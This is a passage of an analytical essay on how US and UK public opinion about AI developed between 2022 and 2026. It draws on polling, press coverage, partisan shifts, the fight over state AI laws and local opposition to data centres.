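Ryazanov and colleagues excluded sites that require a subscription, so they missed Kevin Roose's column on Sydney in The New York Times. They also missed most of the reaction to the extinction statement, because their articles stop on 31 May 2023, the day after it came out. Their results can't show whether the tone darkened in December or only after Sydney, since they compared one six-month block with another. Moral language in American headlines jumped within weeks of ChatGPT's release, which suggests an early change.

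Coverage of some subjects was much more positive, so the press as a whole did not simply frighten people. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,773 news articles, research press releases, videos and Reddit posts about LLMs and health from December 2022 to December 2024. These were generally positive and became more so, and few explained the risks thoroughly.

### What the order of events can show

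The table puts the main public statements and news stories beside the surveys. Techdirt supplied the dates of the LaMDA story and TIME's cover.

| Date | Elites and the press | Surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | | 56% of local officials want AI regulation |
| June 2022 | A Google engineer says that LaMDA, the company's language model, is sentient | |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT, and searches and news coverage soar | |
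| 12–18 December 2022 | | Pew: 38% mainly concerned |
| 26–30 January 2023 | | Monmouth: 55% worried about a threat to human existence, up from 44% in 2015 |
| Mid-February 2023 | Roose's column on Sydney | |
| 22 March 2023 | Pause letter | |
| 3 April 2023 | | YouGov: 46% concerned that AI might end the human race |
| 16 May 2023 | Senate hearing | |
| 30 May 2023 | Extinction statement | |
| May–June 2023 | | 74% of local officials want AI regulation |
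| 12 June 2023 | TIME's cover story, "The End of Humanity" | |
| Mid-June 2023 | | 42% of chief executives say AI could destroy humanity within ten years |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | | Pew: 52% mainly concerned |

Sydney and the open letters came too late to explain the rise that Monmouth had found by January. They may have contributed to the later rise that Pew found, but the dates alone can't show that they did.

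Even a perfect correlation between headlines and public worry would not prove that the headlines caused the worry. ChatGPT may have both worried the public and prompted the coverage, without the press and the public influencing each other.

Readers also influence editors. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said the normal response to a software bug was to fix it and apologise to the customer, but the story about this one had become one of the most-read in the history of The New York Times. Editors who see a story draw that many readers will commission more like it. Weiss-Blatt blames the newspapers for the contest in frightening headlines that followed, but they could not have kept it going without willing readers.

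### Reasons to think that elites led

Concern rose sharply among Americans who had heard only a little about AI, and it rose as much among the over-65s as among the young. So many of the people who became worried can't have been reacting mainly to a chatbot they had used. They probably got most of their impressions from the news or from someone who had read it.

Some of the fears are also hard to acquire just by using a chatbot. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe may notice that it makes mistakes or writes surprisingly well, but is unlikely to conclude that it might end civilisation. Researchers and campaigners had developed that argument over many years. Hardly anyone had an opinion about a six-month pause until the Future of Life Institute proposed one, and within two weeks pollsters found majorities in favour.

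In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, reading headlines about extinction for a few minutes made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe. Americans saw such headlines for months in 2023, so the effect on them may have been larger. But participants answered the questions right after reading, so the effect might have faded within days.

Hatz and colleagues note that political scientists have found people tend to adopt the views of their own party's politicians on issues that divide the parties. In 2023 prominent members of both parties were worried about AI, which could explain why concern rose among both Republicans and Democrats. But concern would also have risen in both parties if people had simply reacted to the technology itself.

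### Reasons to think that people judged for themselves

Americans had doubts about AI long before chatbots became a subject of public debate. Monmouth found nearly as much pessimism about AI's effect on jobs in 2015 as in 2023. Americans had also used social media for years, and many of the senators' complaints about it would have been familiar to parents. People who believed that technology companies had released one harmful product and denied responsibility for it didn't need experts to make them suspicious of the next one.

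This argument would be stronger with better evidence about distrust of the companies. Pew's finding that 59 per cent had little or no confidence in them dates from 2024, so the backlash may have caused some of that distrust. Monmouth's figures predate the backlash, but they concern machines, not the companies that make them.

In June 2022, the press gave heavy coverage to LaMDA, a machine that supposedly had feelings. The public couldn't try it, and many commentators scoffed. Pew's measure of public concern about AI hardly moved between November 2021 and December 2022, so a sensational story was evidently not enough to alarm the country. Worry rose only after millions of people could use a similar system or watch a friend or child use one.

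Zhou and colleagues suggest that such direct experience probably changes how much influence public discussion has. Unlike nanotechnology, which few people could test for themselves, ChatGPT was open to anyone with an internet connection. But its users seem to have liked it. Tweets about it were mostly neutral or positive, and workers who used AI were later less likely to see it as a threat. Using a chatbot can still worry people if it works well enough to threaten their jobs, but direct use can't explain much of the worry among people who had never tried one.

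The public also ignored much of what the most prominent alarmed experts said. In 2023 Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours said that fears of extinction had "largely won the public debate". But Rethink Priorities had found that April that few American adults thought AI was likely to cause extinction within ten years, and that most worried little about AI in their daily lives. People seem to have accepted the general idea that AI was dangerous and applied it to things they already cared about, such as work and privacy.

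That pattern fits the agenda-setting theory of the press, which Zhou and colleagues also use. It holds that news organisations influence which topics people think about much more than they influence people's opinions on them. Reporters and famous researchers probably did a lot to make Americans think about AI in 2023, and they were the source of the fear of extinction among those who held it. They are less likely to have created the suspicion that made so many people respond with worry instead of excitement.

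### How to find out

Pew could compare individual panel members' answers from December 2022 and August 2023 to check whether those who had heard little about AI in December became worried after hearing more. If it had data on news reading and ChatGPT use, it could also compare people who followed the news closely but had never used ChatGPT with ChatGPT users who rarely read the news. Concern should have risen most among the news readers if elites led the public, but among the ChatGPT users too if people were reacting to the technology.

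Such a comparison would still be inconclusive, because anxious people may read more news. Surveys already under way when a big story broke partly avoid this problem. Hatz and colleagues surveyed local officials in May and June 2023, so they could compare those who answered just before the extinction statement with those who answered just after. With 504 officials, they could detect only a large change, and they would have to check that early and late respondents were otherwise alike.

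An experiment could separate the causes better. Researchers would randomly ask some people who had never used a chatbot to use one for a month, send others a weekly selection of real news about AI, and leave a third group alone. They would put Pew's question to everyone several months later to see whether any effect lasted. To measure the influence of elites, they could give everyone the same warning but attribute it to Hinton, to a senator from the reader's party, or to nobody.

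The best time to run this experiment was the autumn of 2022. Today it would be hard to find enough people who have neither used a chatbot nor heard years of argument about AI, and those people would be unusual. Pew's December 2022 survey is therefore especially useful, because it recorded what thousands of people thought before most of the argument began.

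## Whether the hostility faded, and how it became political

Americans were as worried about AI in 2026 as they had been in 2023, although far more of them were using it. This counts against the ordered version of the grief account, which implies that the backlash was a stage and that worry would fall as people got used to the technology. Worry did shift from older people towards the young and from Republicans towards Democrats, and much of the political opposition turned towards data centres.

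### Three years of steady worry

Pew has asked people every year since 2023 whether they are more concerned or more excited about AI. The table gives McClain and Park's figures for the percentage of each age group who were more concerned than excited.

| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
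| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Enthusiasm did not recover either. In June 2026, 9 per cent were more excited than concerned, one point fewer than in 2023, and 37 per cent felt both equally.

If people had been coming to terms with AI at a moderate rate, Pew's surveys would have shown it. Suppose that a fifth of the mainly concerned group stopped being mainly concerned each year and nobody replaced them. The group would have shrunk from 52 per cent in 2023 to 42 per cent in 2024, 33 per cent in 2025 and 27 per cent in 2026.

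But a steady total doesn't mean that the same people stayed worried. If a fifth of the concerned group, about ten adults in every 100, stopped worrying and ten of the other 48 started in the same year, Pew's headline figure would not change. The surveys are therefore evidence against a national drift towards acceptance, but they can't show how many individuals accepted AI.

Concern seems to have shifted considerably within age groups. It rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. The 2026 sample was less than a third the size of the 2023 sample, so the figures for each age group are rough, but both changes are large, and the older group's concern had also fallen in the two previous surveys.

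Some of the change must come from people ageing into and out of each group. About a quarter of the adults under 30 in 2026 had been too young for the 2023 survey. If the rest had kept the views their age group held in 2023, about 94 per cent of the newcomers would have had to be mainly concerned to produce the rise. Since that is hard to believe, many young adults probably became more worried themselves.

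People aged 50 to 64 come closest to what the stage theory would predict. The share who were concerned fell by a fifth, though over three years rather than one. The share who were excited rose only from 7 to 8 per cent. Most of the change was towards mixed feelings, which is a modest sort of acceptance.

### What other surveys found

Max Roser, the founder of Our World in Data, worried that the wording of a single survey might mislead him, so he compared five recent surveys that used probability samples. Negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones in all five (Roser 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*). The table shows three of these surveys, with a second Pew question from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues 2026).

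| Survey in 2026 | What it asked | Negative (%) | Positive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February | AI's effect on society over 20 years | 40 | 16 |
| Quinnipiac, March | Whether AI will do more harm or more good | 55 | 34 |
| Pew, June | More concerned or more excited | 52 | 9 |
| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos, October | Whether AI is bad or good for society | 57 | 42 |

The public is probably less hostile to AI than the ratio Roser pointed out in Pew's June survey suggests, with concerned people outnumbering excited ones by more than five to one. Pew offered a middle answer, which 37 per cent chose, whereas almost everyone in the Ipsos survey chose a side. The positive share was 33 points higher in the Ipsos survey, but the negative share was only five points higher. The questions differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that most people with mixed feelings would call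 AI good if they had to choose.

Strong feelings were more one-sided. In the Ipsos survey, 17 per cent called AI extremely bad for society and 2 per cent called it extremely good.

Fear for human survival may have grown since 2023. Roser cites a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026 in which 73 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI might threaten human survival, and 38 per cent were very concerned. Monmouth's figures in January 2023 were 55 and 25 per cent. The two pollsters worded their questions differently, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain. People can also be concerned about a risk without thinking it is high. When Ipsos asked in October about the chance of human extinction, 33 per cent called it a high risk.

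Americans agreed more about the speed of AI development. In February, 63 per cent told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, and 2 per cent said too slowly. In an AP-NORC poll in October, 64 per cent said it was too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). People in other countries are also pessimistic about AI's effects on jobs and inequality, according to a Pew survey of 37 countries described in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026).

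### More use, but no more enthusiasm

People often come to like a technology by using it, and Americans used AI much more in 2026 than in 2023. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49 per cent used chatbots, up from 33 per cent in 2024, and that about a quarter used one every day. The share who had used ChatGPT rose from 18 per cent in 2023 to 44 per cent in 2026. Pew changed its question in the last year, which may explain some of the rise, but the share had already reached 34 per cent in 2025.

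About six in ten chatbot users, or 30 per cent of all adults, thought that chatbots helped their productivity, while 5 per cent of adults thought that chatbots hurt it. Twice as many thought that chatbots helped their creativity as thought that they hurt it. Yet in the same survey, people who expected AI to have a negative effect on society outnumbered those who expected a positive one by more than two to one.

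A tool that helps each user may still do harm when everyone has it, as cars do when they clog the roads. In Pew's survey, people were less pessimistic about AI's effect on themselves (31 per cent negative, 23 per cent positive) than about its effect on society. The October Ipsos poll found the same pattern, with 50 per cent calling AI good for them personally.

Young adults stand out for their use of AI, yet they are also the most likely to expect it to harm society (48 per cent) and themselves (37 per cent). One likely reason is worry about jobs. McClain and Park found that the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 61 to 73 per cent between 2024 and 2026, while the share of all adults rose from 64 to 71 per cent. Among people over 65 it was 63 per cent. In 2023 concern rose about equally at every age, but since then it has risen most among young adults,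 who have their whole careers ahead of them, so fear for one's livelihood explains more of the concern in 2026 than it did in 2023.

### The British evidence

British surveys also show use spreading without much softening of attitudes. In August 2023, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation found that a third of the public used chatbots at least monthly. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026) surveyed 30,698 people at randomly chosen addresses between November 2025 and March 2026, and 59 per cent had used generative AI in the previous three months. The two surveys asked different questions, but use has clearly grown a great deal. Even so, 74 per cent of people in the DSIT survey were concerned that information from AI might be inaccurate. That survey was the first in its series, so it can't show whether this concern had grown or shrunk.

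A smaller poll, reported in King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026), does allow a comparison over time. The share of British adults who saw more risks than benefits in AI rose from 48 per cent in October 2023 to 52 per cent in June 2026, and the share who saw more benefits fell from 38 to 34 per cent. The first poll had only about 1,100 British respondents, so chance alone could produce a change nearly as large. That makes the four-point shift weak evidence for the headline's claim that AI's popularity was starting to wane. It is safer to say that people became no keener on AI during two and a half years of growing use.

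The same poll found that 42 per cent deliberately limited how much they used AI. Their most common reason was concern about privacy and security, followed by a preference for working the way they already did. Seventy per cent thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI even if they wanted to. Someone who uses AI because her employer has built it into her email has not necessarily accepted it. Jack Stilgoe of University College London, who helped to write the report, said that even the heaviest users were ambivalent, though companies often assume the people most familiar with a technology will like it most.

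Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, have the best evidence on the other side. In December 2025 they asked 2,002 British adults to rate chatbots from 0 (will create more harm than benefit) to 100 (more benefit than harm). After allowing for age, sex, education and politics, people who used chatbots at least weekly scored nearly 19 points higher than everyone else. Seventy-seven per cent of the whole sample felt enthusiastic about the benefits and 70 per cent felt worried about the risks, so at least 47 per cent felt both.

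Using chatbots may make people like them, or people who already like them may use them more. If using chatbots raised a person's attitude by 19 points, and a quarter of the population started using them, the average attitude should rise by almost five points. General opinion surveys show no such rise. Either most of the 19-point difference existed before people started using chatbots, or something else pushed opinion down while use pushed it up. The sample also came from Prolific, an opt-in website, and was unusually willing to use chatbots, since 93 per cent had used one, compared with 58 per cent in an Ipsos study that Enock and Margetts cite.

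### Bans that ended

Some institutions changed their minds quickly, and these cases look most like acceptance. The New York City schools lifted their ban on ChatGPT after four months. The ban had covered only school networks and devices, and schools could ask for an exemption. When the chancellor ended it, he promised teachers guidance and examples of how to use AI in class.

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The authority's main complaints were that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for training on so much of it, and did not check users' ages. In response, OpenAI published more information, gave Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data in training, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. ChatGPT was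 back in Italy by the end of April, though the authority kept its investigation open.

Scientific journals also relaxed their rules. In January 2023 the journal *Science* prohibited authors from using any text generated by ChatGPT, and its editor warned that breaking the rule would count as misconduct. In November it began to allow such text if authors disclosed how they had produced it. It still refused to list an AI system as an author and kept its restrictions on AI-generated images.

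Only the New York schools simply dropped their ban. Italy and *Science* had specific objections, and they lifted their bans when they got some of what they wanted or found a narrower rule. Changing a policy on those terms is not passing through a stage of grief. These decisions also show how institutions behave rather than how people feel. All three bans ended in 2023, but public concern was no lower three years later.

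### How the parties changed places

In 2023, 59 per cent of Republicans were worried about AI, compared with 46 per cent of Democrats, but senators from both parties wanted rules for it. Anderson and Bishop found that the two parties were level by June 2025. By June 2026, 56 per cent of Democrats and 49 per cent of Republicans were worried, according to figures they published that September, which Roser reports. Over three years, concern rose ten points among Democrats and fell ten among Republicans, and the national figure ended where it began.

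The most likely cause of this is the change of president, though some of it could come from worried people changing party. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and the heads of several technology companies attended his inauguration. He revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI and promoted the industry's expansion. He has since called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

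The answers to Pew's questions about trust fit this explanation well. The table shows the percentages who had little or no confidence in each group, using figures from Gottfried and colleagues. The figures for each party include independents who lean towards it.

| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 70 | 61 | 54 | 74 |
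| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60 | 53 | 59 | 65 |

Each party trusted the government less when the other party ran it. In a separate Pew survey in March 2025, 36 per cent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 54 per cent of Republicans. Democrats were more likely to trust the European Union to do so, at 54 per cent compared with a third of Republicans, according to Anderson and Bishop.

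Democrats and Republicans also came to differ over AI companies. The Washington Times (2026) reported in May that, in the Axios Harris ranking of corporate reputations, the two parties had rated AI companies about equally in 2024, but Democrats' opinions had since soured while Republicans' had improved.

Democrats' worry had already risen by 15 points between 2021 and 2023, when a Democrat was president, so partisanship can't explain all of it. Trump's enthusiasm also didn't make Republicans enthusiastic, since only about one in ten of them was more excited than concerned about AI in 2026.

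The October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos found a wider gap between the parties than Pew had, probably because its question offered no middle answer. Sixty-three per cent of Democrats and 58 per cent of independents called AI bad for society. Republicans were almost evenly divided, with 51 per cent calling it good and 47 per cent bad. The gap on specific dangers varied by subject. Majorities in both parties saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs or hack secure computer systems. But 66 per cent of Democrats and 36 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk of greater economic inequality, a subject on which the parties already disagreed. Forty per cent of Democrats and 24 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction.

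### The fight over state laws

The main dispute over AI in Congress in 2025 did not divide the parties this way. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters of this provision, including Senator Ted Cruz and much of the industry, argued that companies could not compete with China while obeying fifty sets of rules.

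Many of the loudest opponents were Republicans, including 17 governors and Senator Josh Hawley. Senator Marsha Blackburn represents Tennessee, where a state law protects musicians from AI copies of their voices. She negotiated a five-year version with Cruz that included exceptions, then withdrew her support. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to one to remove the proposal from the bill.

The lopsided vote makes the Senate look more united against AI than it was. Some senators mainly disliked Congress overruling the states, and once the proposal was certain to fail, its remaining supporters had little reason to vote for it. Still, the vote shows that few senators wanted to be on record as shielding AI companies from regulation. Supporters tried again later in the year and failed, and in December Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.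 The conflict was between the president and the states, and his own party was divided over it.

### Opposition to data centres

The newest objection is to data centres, the large sites full of computers where AI companies train and run their models. They need a great deal of electricity and often water for cooling. Few people outside the industry argued about them in 2023. Gallup first asked about them in 2026, and The Washington Times (2026) reported that seven in ten adults did not want an AI data centre near them, while 27 per cent would support one.

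Opposition to data centres grew quickly over the following months. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply*, the most informative survey, found that the share of adult citizens who opposed a data centre near their home rose by 12 points to 61 per cent between spring and summer 2026. Their other opinions about AI did not change over those four months. Thirty-nine per cent expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years, statistically the same as before, and 68 per cent still thought the government had done too little to regulate it. If people had turned against data centres because they were turning against AI, both figures should have risen.

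A poll for CNBC, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), supports this. Among supporters of Trump's MAGA movement, nearly 55 per cent wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, and 27 per cent wanted a pause. But only 29 per cent would support a data centre within ten miles of their home, and 40 per cent would oppose it.

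Opponents of data centres give mostly practical reasons. *American opposition to AI grows* (Alexander, 2026) notes that in a July Fox News poll they named energy and water most often, and dislike of AI far less often. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 77 per cent feared higher electricity costs, according to Traders Union's *U.S. voters show resistance to AI data center expansion, Reuters/Ipsos poll finds*. Worry about the environment has also grown in both parties over the past year, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026).

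Electricity bills may matter less than those answers suggest. *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026), from Harvard's Salata Institute, describes polling in which many people were more concerned about how a data centre would affect life in their community. The Reuters/Ipsos figures are consistent with this. Seventy-seven per cent worried about the cost of electricity but only 57 per cent opposed a data centre in their own community, so at least a fifth of the public worried about bills without opposing one.

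### Old objections and new ones

Fears about jobs, privacy, false information and loss of control were common in 2023 and still are. People also discussed inequality then, though pollsters asked about it less. Environmental criticism is older than ChatGPT; Bender, Gebru and their colleagues were writing about carbon emissions in 2021. Families who object to a data center because of higher electricity bills, noise or the loss of farmland have a different complaint, which they could also make about a warehouse or a steelworks.

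This makes it risky to treat the 2026 opposition as a larger version of the 2023 backlash. A poll that finds 70 per cent against local data centres is not evidence that 70 per cent dislike AI. Someone may oppose a data centre without minding ChatGPT, and an illustrator who hates image generators may have no data centre nearby to oppose.

The new objections are also easier to settle. A company can pay for its own power supply, recycle its water or build somewhere else, but no such concession would satisfy someone who thinks a machine should never judge a criminal case. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, has demanded that data centres protect the electricity grid, conserve water and pass no costs on to families. Alexander links to his announcement that OpenAI had agreed to these demands.

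Still, the two kinds of opposition are partly connected. Democrats are more worried about AI in general and more hostile to data centres. In CNBC's poll, 80 per cent of them opposed one nearby and 4 per cent supported it. *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds* (Long and Blaeser, 2026) reported that attitudes had become more negative and more partisan in six months. Fifty-three per cent of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 opposed a data centre within three miles of their home, compared with 33 per cent of Trump's voters, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*. Some people who tell pollsters they are worried about water may dislike the whole industry and be giving a more respectable reason, as psychologists suspect opponents of AI art do. The Annenberg figures suggest that this was not the main reason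 opposition grew, but it may partly explain how high opposition is.

### Moratoria and the midterms

Local anger soon became policy. By June 2026 fourteen states were considering moratoria on new data centres, Traders Union reported, and in July New York introduced one. The president's administration, by contrast, had told federal agencies to speed up permits, Volcovici and Lange reported for Reuters, though only one American in three approved of the pace of construction. In October, the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) estimated that public opposition had stalled or blocked more than $100 billion of projects. The Monitor treats this as a threat to American security.

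Unlike the pause that technology leaders proposed in 2023, a moratorium on data centres can work for a state's residents even if no other state adopts one. Companies can still build in the next state, so it is a poor way to slow AI down, but most of its supporters don't say that is their goal.

Politicians seem to have followed the voters. In a passage Alexander quotes, the Democratic pollster Anna Greenberg told The New York Times that this was "very much a bottom up, organic movement". Alexander's state representative also said that angry residents had told her about data centres, not the other way round. Neither is a neutral witness, but the timing supports them. Gallup first asked its question because residents were already fighting data centres in many parts of the country.

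By the campaign for the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, candidates in both parties were presenting themselves as opponents of data centres. In Michigan, the Republican Senate candidate Mike Rogers supported a one-year moratorium. In Pennsylvania, the Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, ran an advertisement calling his Republican challenger, Stacy Garrity, the "number one fan of data centers". Her advertisement blamed him for "data centers in our backyards". Pennsylvanians who hated data centres could have voted for either candidate, so the result can't show how much the issue influenced voters.
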